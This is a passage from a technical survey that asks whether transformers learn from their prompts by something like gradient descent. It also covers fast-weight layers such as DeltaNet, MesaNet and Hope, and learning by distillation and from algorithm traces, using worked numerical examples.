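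$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^T\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and the new input as the query. Dai and colleagues then ran the argument in reverse. They removed the softmax from an attention head and separated the contribution of the examples from that of the question's own tokens:

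$$\Big(W_{zero} + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)q$$

Here W_zero is the matrix the head would apply without any examples, and the sum over the example tokens looks like an update to it. Dai and colleagues call the values v_i "meta-gradients", by analogy with the error signals in the first formula.

The weak point of the derivation by Dai and colleagues is its analogy between a language model's attention values and errors. The algebra holds for any values, including random ones, so it does not require them to contain errors. In the linear-attention construction by von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, the values contain the remaining errors on the examples.

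Their case therefore depends on experiments with two pretrained models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They compared each model when given up to 32 examples in its prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those examples, once each and in the same order. Fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

In the smaller model, prompting corrected about 86% of the cases that fine-tuning corrected, and in the larger one about 89%. But prompting was right in about 76% of all cases with either model, averaged over the datasets, so much of the overlap might have occurred between any two methods that work. The two methods also differed a lot in accuracy. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with prompting. Some of that gap may come from the choice of examples, since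 Dai and colleagues picked the set that worked best in the prompt.

They also measured whether prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention outputs in the same direction. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with almost 0 for random changes. So the directions are related, but random changes are a weak comparison. Both methods make the model more likely to answer with words such as "positive" and "negative", which could produce some similarity by itself. Fine-tuning on examples with scrambled answers would have been a better comparison.

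### What the critics compared

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that, for a given task, there are transformer weights that carry out gradient descent. The second is that any model trained on ordinary text learns every well-defined task from its prompt by gradient descent. They argue that hand-built weights, and networks trained directly on regression tasks, support only the first.

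They also doubt that language models contain anything like the hand-built weights. Von Oswald's construction divides the step size by the number of examples, so the network would need a way to determine that number, and with no examples the formula divides by zero. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero. Real models have far fewer entries near zero. GPT-J, another open model, also stayed about equally good at learning from prompts over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing, so this ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

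These observations rule out those particular matrices, but many different weights compute the same function. For example, applying the same rotation to all the keys and queries leaves every attention score unchanged, although the matrices lose most of their zeros. Von Oswald and colleagues' 2023 study partly answers the complaint about training tasks, because its networks trained only on next-item prediction, though on artificial sequences.

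Shen and colleagues' other argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the slopes from all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but a language model's answers often depend on it. Shen and colleagues put eight examples from a dataset of news topics into ten orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. Prompting and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order, and the researchers conclude that the two are probably not equivalent.

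This rules out exact gradient descent on the whole batch, but not an approximation to it. In a language model, earlier examples can't use later ones, so even a network built to do gradient descent would be sensitive to their order. Suppose the linear-attention layers from the previous section receive the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), and each example can use only itself and those before it. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for 3 after two layers is 5.70, or 5.64 if the examples are reversed. Dai and colleagues had also fine-tuned on one example at a time, which makes the result depend on order too.

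A direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, using three measures of performance, is stronger evidence against hidden fine-tuning. The relation between the two methods varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples, and they changed the output probabilities differently.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the account by von Oswald and colleagues, in which gradient descent fits a small model held in the activations. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) could change billions of weights, whereas an inner learner might adjust a single slope, so there is no particular reason to expect the same answers from both. Shen and colleagues themselves call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Deutch, Magar and colleagues also re-examined it in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). *From Words to Numbers* (2024) cites both critiques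 and describes the extent of gradient descent in pretrained transformers as still under debate.

### Copying and recognising instead of fitting

Examples in a prompt could also help without any general learning algorithm. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

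Suppose the text is "zorb blue mip red zorb". An attention head in an earlier layer has already recorded at each position which word came before it, so the position of "blue" stores a record of "zorb". At the final "zorb", the induction head's query matches that record, and the head raises the score for "blue" as the next word. This takes only two layers of attention and works for words that never appeared in training.

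The same mechanism can classify text if the match can be approximate. After the example "awful film: negative", a model could label "dreadful film" as negative because the two phrases have similar activations. This is the retrieval method from the previous section. It has no error signal, but it can still improve as the prompt gets longer because a close match becomes more likely.

The other explanation is task recognition, in which the model learned to judge sentiment during training and uses the examples only to identify that as the task. Xie and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022, in which the model infers which of the concepts from its training applies. Wies and colleagues similarly concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The film-review results also fit this explanation, because the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without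 any examples, so it already had most of the ability.

Two prompts help distinguish between the explanations. One contains film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise is labelled "negative" and criticism "positive", followed by a new favourable review for the model to label. The other contains the pairs (1, 5), (2, 8) and (3, 11), followed by 10, which the model has to pair with a number.

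| How the model uses the examples | Label for the favourable review | Answer for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from the most similar example | negative | 11 |
| Recognises a familiar task | positive | 32 only if this rule is familiar |
| Fits a rule to the examples | negative | 32 |

One model may do all three on different prompts. *From Words to Numbers* reports that language models can do regression well when given examples, which is hard to explain by copying alone. But a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. It could first recognise that the rule is a straight line and then estimate the slope.

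### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take an approach that doesn't require removing the softmax. In a transformer block, attention passes its output to the MLP, whose first step is to multiply by a matrix W. Let z be the attention output for a question on its own, and let z + d be the output when the prompt also contains the context. If z is not zero, then

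$$W(z+d) = (W+U)z, \qquad U = \frac{(Wd)\,z^T}{\|z\|^2}$$

For example, take W = (1, 2), z = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). The left side is (1, 2) · (1, 1) = 3. On the right, Wd is 2 and the squared length of z is 1, so U = (2, 0) and W + U = (3, 2). The right side is then (3, 2) · (1, 0) = 3. Adding the context therefore has exactly the same effect on the block's output as leaving it out and adding U to the weights.

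Other updates would also work. In this example, the second entry of U could be any number because z has a zero there. U is the smallest update that works, and it doesn't change what W does to inputs at right angles to z. It also has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same list. Other researchers have used rank-one changes to edit single facts in language models, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that such edits may act on the mechanism the model uses to adapt to its prompt.

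The model never computes U. Dherin and colleagues say plainly that they are describing a different computation that gives the same output as the one the hardware performs. That is enough for a mathematical equivalence, but it doesn't settle whether the model is learning.

### What the identity leaves open

The identity holds for any d. If d is (5, −3), then Wd is −1 and U is (−1, 0), and both sides equal 0. So an update U exists whether the context contains correct examples, wrong ones or random characters. Dherin and colleagues note that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. An untrained network gains no skill from its prompt, so the existence of U can't show that a trained one learned anything.

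U also depends on the question. If W and d stay as in the first example but z is (0, 1) for a second question, the block's true output with the context is (1, 2) · (0, 2) = 4. The first update gives (3, 2) · (0, 1) = 2, the same as with no context. The correct update for this question is (0, 2). Each question therefore has a separate update, which can be calculated only after the model has processed that question together with the context. This differs from using gradient descent to fit a line to some examples, where one change of slope applies to every later question.

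Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the updates as gradient descent. U changes with each token added to the context, and they define a loss for each step whose gradient produces exactly that change. But any sequence of numbers can be described this way. Suppose a weight goes from 1 to 4 and then to 2. With a step size of 1, this is gradient descent on the loss −3w followed by gradient descent on the loss 2w. Neither loss has a minimum, and nothing improves along the way. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows from the algebra, and they say the substance of their result is that each step measures the effect of one more token on the attention output.

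The further evidence all comes from linear regression. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the update becomes one step of gradient descent on the squared error. This again proves that such weights exist. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression tasks, the outputs with the context differed by only about a millionth from the outputs with the updated weights, but this checks the algebra, not whether the model learns this way.

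In a more informative experiment, researchers fine-tuned the MLP weights of a transformer trained on regression, using the same examples that appeared in the prompt. The error on new questions fell in much the same way with fine-tuning as with prompting, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. Random examples would satisfy the identity but wouldn't reduce the error, so this suggests that the network's updates help it do the task. But the network had been trained on exactly this kind of task, so further tests are needed to show whether the result extends to language models.

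Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent layer. With attention, each additional example changed the update less and less, but with the recurrent layer the updates never settled. They suggest that this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, softmax attention would tend to settle even without learning, because it returns an average. Adding one item changes an average of a hundred items less than an average of two.

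Their last experiment deals with the update's dependence on the question. For a one-layer transformer, they calculated the updates for up to 100 questions about the same context and fitted a single fixed update to all of them. As the number of questions grew, the fixed update worked almost as well on new questions as on those used to fit it. In this small network, much of what the context contributes can therefore be stored in a single change to the weights. However, the fitting happens outside the network and requires first running the network many times with the full context.

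In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extend the identity. Dherin and colleagues' simplest result covers only the last token and the first block, while they prove a version for every token position and every block, with the residual connections and layer normalization that transformers typically use. The extended identity requires a change to the MLP's final bias as well as the rank-one change to its first weight matrix. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the match in a 5-layer transformer trained on regression and suggest language models as a next step.

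The generalisation lets researchers calculate these updates for a real language model, but gives no further reason to call them learning. If anything, the identity is less useful for finding the transformers that learn, because it holds in every block of every such transformer. In later blocks, the identity also removes only part of the context, because the question's activations already contain information that earlier blocks took from the examples.

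### Replacing a prompt with a gradient step

If a prompt acts like fine-tuning, a gradient step on the text of the prompt should have much the same effect as the prompt itself. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model scored 87.7% with the passage in its prompt. After one gradient step on the passage, without the passage in its prompt, it scored 47.3%.

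They then tried to close the gap with a version of MAML whose inner loop took one gradient step on a passage. The outer loop trained the model so that its answers after this step matched those the original model gave with the passage in its prompt. Training it on the correct answers instead worked about equally well, and the figures here come from that variant. The score on SQuAD rose to 58.6%, and to 72.0% when both loops changed only a small set of added weights. On WikiText, where the model had to continue a text, a gradient step scored 29.1% before the outer-loop training and 37.2% after it, compared with 43.0% for prompting.

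The gain came mostly from the passages rather than from better guessing. Few of the newly correct answers were also correct before the gradient step, and a step on an irrelevant passage reduced accuracy. But the ability transferred poorly between datasets. After outer-loop training on WikiText, the model scored about 48% on SQuAD, barely above the original 47.3%. Storing several passages was also hard. A model trained to take in 16 at once scored 46.6% on questions about them, against 42.6% for a model without the outer loop.

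This is evidence against treating the prompt as a form of ordinary fine-tuning. The two had very different effects until an outer loop made them more alike, and even then the match was partial. Zhang and colleagues used a single step of fixed size, so more steps or a different step size might give a closer match. They also suspect that more data would help on SQuAD, because the error was still falling when the training examples ran out.

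### Learning from scored attempts

In all these experiments, the context contains either right answers or text to learn from. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) study prompts that contain a model's own earlier outputs, each with a score. The model then has to produce a better output. The scores make such a prompt closer to reinforcement learning than to regression.

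They compare the process to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. It makes an output more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if its reward is below average. Their construction is a linear attention layer whose keys contain only the scores r_i and whose values contain the outputs, represented as lists of numbers y_i. For N outputs, it adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\, y_i$$

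to the activations at the current position, where η is the step size. Suppose output (1, 0) scores 0.8, output (0, 1) scores 0.2, and η is 1. If the layer receives the raw scores, it adds (0.4, 0.1), which favours both outputs over anything not in the prompt. If it receives the scores minus their average, it adds (0.15, −0.15), which favours the good output and counts against the poor one. Only the version with the average subtracted matches REINFORCE exactly, and only if the final readout is also very simple. The prompts in the experiments contained raw scores, and Kaneko and Baldwin accordingly claim a structural analogy and not an equivalence.

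They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they sampled eight outputs, scored them, and listed them in the prompt from worst to best. They then measured how much the list changed the probability of each output. The rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, and was highest for the largest model.

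When they shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlation fell almost to zero, which they take as causal evidence that the models use the numbers. This conclusion follows if they compared the changes with each output's original score. If they instead used the shuffled scores that the model saw, a model that relied on the numbers should have kept a high correlation. Removing the scores gives a result that is easier to interpret. On DROP, the average correlation was 0.63 with decimal scores and 0.06 without any, so the explicit scores clearly matter.

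Kaneko and Baldwin also found attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, whose query–key products rose with the scores. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.5 increased the correlation by 15 to 23%, and halving them reduced it by 31 to 42%. The same changes to random heads changed it by less than 5%. These interventions are better evidence than a similarity score because they show that particular parts of a pretrained model help produce the behaviour.

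This result still doesn't show that the behaviour is a policy gradient. The model is told to produce a higher-scoring output, so it would also favour outputs with high scores if it simply imitated the best examples. To compare prompting with a policy gradient directly, Kaneko and Baldwin fine-tuned each model with one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. The resulting probability changes had an average similarity of about 0.55 to those from prompting, but any method that favours high scores should produce some agreement. The main difference between REINFORCE and imitation is that REINFORCE makes poor outputs less likely, which imitation need not do. A rank correlation can't distinguish them, because it is the same whether the worst outputs became less likely or only gained less probability than the others.

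## Layers designed to keep learning while the network runs

Engineers can build a network that fits a model to the examples in its input, although it is still unclear whether language models learn from their prompts this way. Some architectures have hidden layers that each contain a small model, which a fixed rule updates as the network reads a text. Reading 3 holds by design in these networks, unlike in networks whose learning procedures arose in training.

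As in attention, trained weights turn the previous layer's output into keys k, values v and queries q. The small model, often just a matrix S, learns to predict values from keys, and the layer returns its prediction for the query. The key-value pairs are the examples, S is the state, and the gap between v and Sk is the error signal. The fourth mark of learning, better performance on new cases, depends on the outer loop, because the small model can generalize only if training has found keys and values that make earlier parts of a text informative about later ones.

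### Fast weights and self-reference

Researchers call the numbers in S fast weights, because they change with every token while the trained weights stay fixed. Schmidhuber introduced a version of the idea in the early 1990s. In its simplest form, the update is

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\, v k^T$$

where β is the step size. If S starts at zero, the output for a query q is the sum of the values v_i, each multiplied by β(k_i · q), which is linear attention. Ordinary attention keeps the key and value of every token, so its memory and its work per token grow with the text, while S always stays the same size. The disadvantage, as von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *MesaNet*, is limited capacity. If keys have d entries, at most d of them can be at right angles to each other, so a layer that stores more than d pairs can't retrieve them all without error.

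This Hebbian update also has no real error signal. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, S goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 1. If the layer processes the same pairs again, S reaches the correct slope of 2, but a third pass takes it to 3. The rule is gradient descent on the loss −v · Sk, which has no minimum, so the updates don't stop at the correct slope.

A fast-weight layer also can't change the weights that produce its keys and values. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a recurrent network that can change any of its weights. Every connection has a binary address, so ten units can address 1,024 connections. At each step, some units select an address, and the network receives the weight stored there as an input. Other units select an address and an amount to add to the weight stored there. The network also receives its own errors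 as inputs. The addressable connections include those that control the addressing, so in principle the network can change how it modifies its weights.

Gradient descent still chooses the starting weights, favouring those whose later self-modifications reduce the total error over a training sequence. Schmidhuber argued that some part of the system has to stay fixed, because otherwise nothing would guarantee that the system prefers better results to worse ones. He presented the network as a theoretical possibility, without experiments, and expected gradient descent to get stuck often in poor solutions. With n connections, the computation for each step grows as n² log n, so doubling the connections more than quadruples it.

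### The delta rule

Later work mostly left the trained weights alone and improved the update to S. DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the delta rule, an error-correcting method that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer checks what S already predicts for the new key and learns only from the difference. Its loss on the newest pair is half the squared error:

$$L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v - Sk\|^2, \qquad \nabla L(S) = -(v - Sk)\,k^T$$

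A gradient step of size β subtracts β times this slope, which gives the delta rule:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^T$$

S starts at 0, so the layer predicts 0 for the pair (1, 2). The error is 2, and S rises by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. For the pair (2, 4), the layer predicts 0.4. The error is 3.6, so S rises by 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 = 0.72, to 0.92. For the query 3, the layer then returns 2.76, well short of the correct answer, 6. A second reading of the pairs would bring S to about 1.42 and a third to about 1.69, with S approaching 2 without passing it.

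In the linear-attention construction from 2022, each layer takes one gradient step on all the examples, so taking more steps requires more layers. A delta-rule layer takes a step at every token, but each step uses only the newest pair.

### Larger inner models

In test-time training layers, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, the small model inside the layer can be an MLP instead of a matrix, and gradient descent updates its weights as the network reads. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the inner model and its loss as the two main design choices. The loss is self-supervised, so its targets come from the input. If the inner model is a single linear layer and the loss is Hebbian, the result is again linear attention. *DeltaTTT* (October 2026) continues this work by optimizing a nonlinear memory one layer at a time.

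Updating a model after every token is slow on hardware built for parallel work, so designers often split the text into chunks and compute all the errors in a chunk from the state at its start. If both pairs in the example fall into one chunk, the second error is 4 instead of 3.6, and S ends at 1 instead of 0.92. The Hebbian rule gives the same result, because the errors don't reflect any updates made since the chunk began.

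Titans, a design that Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, adds momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. *Titans* (2025) reports tests in which a model must find one item in long filler text. On the hardest version, with 16,000 tokens, test-time training layers, DeltaNet and Mamba2, another recurrent design, all scored 0%. Titans scored 80.6% with its memory alone and up to 95.2% combined with attention.

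Some of the evidence for Titans may be weaker than these scores suggest. Von Oswald and colleagues criticize its language-modelling comparisons for using one learning rate for every model, which can put some of them at a disadvantage. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had to rebuild the design because its code was not public, and they tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting time series and making recommendations. It didn't always beat established methods, which they attribute to chunking, but the memory module consistently improved on attention-only models.

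### MesaNet

In the worked example, the delta rule reaches only 0.92, although the first pair alone is enough to reveal the slope. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this delay by solving for the best S at every token. MesaNet is a practical version of the mesa-layer from the 2023 study of transformers trained on artificial sequences. It minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \zeta_i\,\|v_i - Sk_i\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|S\|^2$$

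where i runs over all the pairs so far, ζ_i gives older pairs less weight, and λ penalizes large entries in S. (The actual layer has a separate λ for each entry of the key.) If nothing is forgotten, the solution for the two pairs is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i v_i k_i}{\lambda + \sum_i k_i^2} = \frac{10}{\lambda + 5}$$

Without regularization, λ is 0 and S is 2, the same as after the first pair. MesaNet always uses some regularization, so its answer would be slightly lower. With λ = 1, S is about 1.67, the same as the Bayesian estimate in the earlier example. The layer doesn't have to store past tokens, because the two sums contain everything the solution requires.

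With keys of realistic length, the layer has to solve a system of equations for each query instead of dividing. MesaNet approximates the solution in up to 30 steps. The earlier mesa-layer had to process tokens one after another, which made it about ten times slower to train at 400 million parameters.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with other designs by changing only the layers that move information between positions. They trained every model on the same data in the same order and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The table shows average perplexity over six text collections after training on 50 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with controlled forgetting.

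| Parameters | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 million | 20.49 | 20.35 | 20.34 | 19.89 |
| 400 million | 16.00 | 15.79 | 15.67 | 15.66 |
| 1 billion | 14.05 | 13.87 | 13.79 | 13.79 |

With only 15 billion training tokens, MesaNet had higher perplexity than the transformer at 145 million parameters (21.47 against 21.26) but lower perplexity at 400 million (16.93 against 17.15). That lead disappeared with more data. Solving the inner problem fully improved perplexity by less than 1% over Gated DeltaNet, which takes a single low-compute step per token.

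The averages don't show that MesaNet predicted better than the transformer for roughly the first 500 tokens and worse after that. On questions that require recalling details from the text, the 1-billion-parameter transformer scored 52.3% and MesaNet 41.8%. One likely reason is that attention can look back at any earlier token when the question appears, whereas a recurrent layer can use only what it stored before then. Results on learning from examples in the prompt were mixed. With 100 examples of unscrambling words, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%, but the transformer was better at translation at 400 million parameters.

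MesaNet also did much better than the transformer on texts longer than those in training. At 4,000 tokens, about twice the training length, the transformer's perplexity rose to 60.5, while MesaNet's was 11.7. But a transformer that could attend to only the last 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 12.0, so a low perplexity on a long text doesn't show that a layer retains information from the beginning.

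Von Oswald and colleagues call the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming. With 30 solver steps, the layer needs roughly 30 times as many operations as linear attention. If it stops once the solution is accurate enough, it averages about nine steps and predicts just as well. MesaNet still generated text at speeds competitive with other recurrent layers, because generation speed depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

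Even in MesaNet, where the researchers specified the solver, ordinary training determines which keys and values the solver receives, and so what each layer learns to predict.

### What Nested Learning measured

*Nested Learning* extends these designs in a model called Hope. The layers described above use fixed weights to produce the keys and values, while Hope uses small MLPs that also learn while the network runs, partly from targets they generate themselves. This revives part of Schmidhuber's 1993 idea, although the form of the update rule stays fixed. Hope also has a chain of further MLPs that update at different rates, so the slower ones retain information for longer.

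At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. At 760 million, the scores were 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.1%. However, von Oswald and colleagues found that seeing more of the text hardly helps on a group of tests that includes six of these eight. On that group, a transformer that could see only the last four tokens averaged 49.6%, compared with 51.6% for a full transformer. Hope's gains may be real, but these tests aren't good evidence that learning from the text caused them.

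Recall tests the memory more directly, and the transformer did better than Hope on all six question-answering datasets, scoring 67.3% to Hope's 41.9% on one of them. When the models had to pick out the right item from several similar ones in 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. Hope still outperformed the other attention-free models in both comparisons. Hope and a standard LSTM both scored 100% on tests that the transformer failed, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones.

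Removing parts of Hope provides better evidence about self-modification. When the weights that produce the values stayed fixed during a text, perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.90, more than for any other change. Keeping the key weights fixed raised it to 13.77, while keeping the query weights fixed made almost no difference. So it seems to help if a layer can adjust the examples it learns from.

Another experiment tested whether models could learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Ordinary in-context learning performed much worse than when each language was learned alone. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost recovered the single-language performance. *Nested Learning* nevertheless concludes that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity must discard some information to make room for more. There is little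 independent evidence. *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction with only 30.6 million parameters, notes that no official code or weights exist.

### Whether every component is a learner

*Nested Learning* argues more broadly that every component of a network, along with the procedure that trains it, learns from its own stream of data. In this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. Attention and MLPs differ mainly in how often they update, since attention adapts at every token and the MLPs of a finished transformer never change.

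The problem with this view is that a process isn't necessarily learning just because its updates can be written as gradient steps. The rank-one updates that describe the effect of a prompt are one example, and momentum in ordinary training is another. Momentum keeps a running sum m of past gradients, and adding a number g to m is a gradient step on the loss −gm. *Nested Learning* therefore treats momentum as a memory that learns to compress gradients, but momentum only adds up what it receives and has no errors to correct.

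Test-time regression is a narrower framework. As *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes it, a layer's design consists of the kind of model the layer fits to keys and values and the algorithm it uses to fit that model. DeltaNet fits a linear model by gradient descent. Ordinary attention also qualifies, because its weighted average is kernel smoothing, an established statistical method. The framework makes layers easier to compare, but it groups those that correct errors with those that only store and average.

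Hope's results don't settle the matter either, because someone who thought of Hope only as an elaborate fast-weight network could have built it and gotten the same scores. The best argument for the thesis is probably that it suggests useful designs, which could be true even if "learner" is the wrong word for many of the components.

Even layers built to learn may not work as intended. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that a broad class of test-time training layers can be rewritten as learned linear attention. The delta rule is a simple case. In the worked example, the second update shrinks the first pair's contribution to S from 0.2 to 0.12 and adds 0.8 from the second pair. The total, 0.92, is a weighted sum of the values 2 and 4, with weights that depend only on the keys and the step size.

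This doesn't by itself show that the layer isn't learning, since the predictions of linear regression are also weighted sums of the training answers. A stronger objection is that Liu and colleagues report several kinds of behaviour that contradict the idea that these layers memorize keys and values. If a layer's usefulness doesn't depend on how well it fits the pairs, its error signal isn't serving its intended purpose. MesaNet provides some evidence that the fit does matter, because cutting the number of solver steps made its predictions worse, especially late in a text. But that model had trained with 30 steps, so any change to that number might have made its predictions worse.

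### Use in deployed models

As of October 2026, the research on these layers doesn't establish whether any deployed frontier model uses them. The largest MesaNet has 1 billion parameters, and the largest Hope trained from scratch has 1.3 billion. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* calls Hope a "proof-of-concept". Delta-rule layers are more likely to be in use. Two open models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, appear to combine them with ordinary attention, though it is debatable whether either counts as a frontier model. Fast weights normally last only for the current text, so these layers raise fewer oversight problems than a model that permanently keeps what it learns during use.

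## Learning from the outputs of algorithms outside the network

The layers of MesaNet and Hope learn because their designers built an update rule into them. Under Reading 4, an ordinary network without such a rule can train on data that another algorithm produced. The question is how much of that algorithm the network acquires.

What a network can learn from another algorithm's outputs depends largely on what the data records. A chess program's records might contain only the move it chose in each position, or also the lines of play it examined first. If the program learned to play by practice, the records might cover every game since its first, including its blunders. A network trained on such records could learn the program's answers, its intermediate steps or its way of improving. Networks can also pick up traits of the source that are unrelated to the recorded task.

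### Answers

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another model, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it to transfer the knowledge of a large model or group of models to a network small enough for everyday use. Once trained, the student doesn't need the teacher, whereas a stacked model has to run its first-level models on every new case.

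The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities and not just its top answer. Suppose a photograph of a husky has the label "dog", and the teacher's scores are 10 for "dog", 5 for "wolf" and 0 for "truck". Hinton and colleagues turn scores z into probabilities with

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly:

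| Training target | Dog | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Teacher, T = 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The label treats "wolf" and "truck" as equally wrong, but the teacher's probabilities show that this dog looks a little like a wolf. A higher temperature raises the probability for "wolf" enough to affect training. The slope for each score is proportional to the gap between the student's probability and the target. If the student starts by giving each class a probability of one third, the label pushes "wolf" and "truck" down equally, while the targets at T = 5 push "truck" down almost three times as hard as "wolf".

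On the MNIST digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. Only the large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, so the smaller one seems to have learned something about shifted digits from the probabilities alone. Any remedy for overfitting might have produced part of the gain, though, because the smaller network had none when it made 146 errors.

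A second experiment is more convincing. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because one constant in its output layer was too low. After they raised that constant, it misclassified 14. They chose the size of the increase using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But a lookup table could not have recognised any of these digits, so the student must have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.

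*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives theoretical support for learning this way, proving that distilling a model can take far fewer resources than learning the same task from scratch.

The student still acquires a fixed rule for turning images into digits. The rule generalizes well, but after training it does not improve as the student classifies more digits. Distillation is therefore a clear case of Reading 4 in which the network copies behaviour rather than a way of learning.

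### Intermediate steps

Many procedures produce the same answers, so a network trained only on answers won't necessarily learn the procedure that produced them. Neural algorithmic reasoning also trains networks on the intermediate steps. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) records runs of 30 textbook algorithms for sorting, searching, finding paths and similar tasks. Each record contains the input, the output and the intermediate states, which researchers call hints.

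Insertion sort starts on the list 3, 1, 2 by moving the 1 in front of the 3, which gives 1, 3, 2, and then moves the 2 into place. The intermediate list, 1, 3, 2, is the hint. A network trained on hints has to reproduce this list as well as the sorted one, which favours insertion sort over other ways of sorting.

The usual choice is a graph neural network, in which every node of a graph has its own list of numbers and updates it from its neighbours' lists. This suits an algorithm such as breadth-first search, which starts from one node and, at each step, marks all the unmarked neighbours of marked nodes. One round of updates can carry out one step, and the network reuses the same weights in every round.

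A classical algorithm works on inputs of any size, so larger inputs are a good test of whether a network has learned the algorithm or only an approximation that works at familiar sizes. The CLRS benchmark tests graphs four times as large as those in training, and *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) raises this to up to 100 times. Larger graphs also take more steps. Breadth-first search from one end of a chain needs 9 steps for 10 nodes and 39 for 40 nodes, so the network has to run for more rounds than it did in training.

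So far, the networks have mostly learned approximations. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) reports that they had improved a lot but still struggled with inputs unlike the training data. One reason is that they work with continuous numbers, so small errors can build up. If each step were right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoiled the result, the network would be right about 91% of the time on the chain of 10 nodes, 68% on the chain of 40, and almost never on a chain of 1,000.

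The usual ways of improving generalization in image recognition don't carry over to networks that learn algorithms. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi (2022) argues that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, doesn't help because its assumptions often fail. A mirror image of a dog still shows a dog, but removing one connection from a graph can change the shortest path. Standard validation scores are also uninformative, so it is hard to tell during training which network will perform well on larger inputs. Combining a design change with an existing type of network beat the previous best result by 3% on average.

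Even a network that ran insertion sort perfectly would not be learning, because sorting one list doesn't make it better at sorting the next. A network can learn how to learn from an algorithm's steps if the algorithm is itself a learning algorithm. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's imitation of backpropagation is an example, but it required access to the internals of backpropagation.

### Ways of improving

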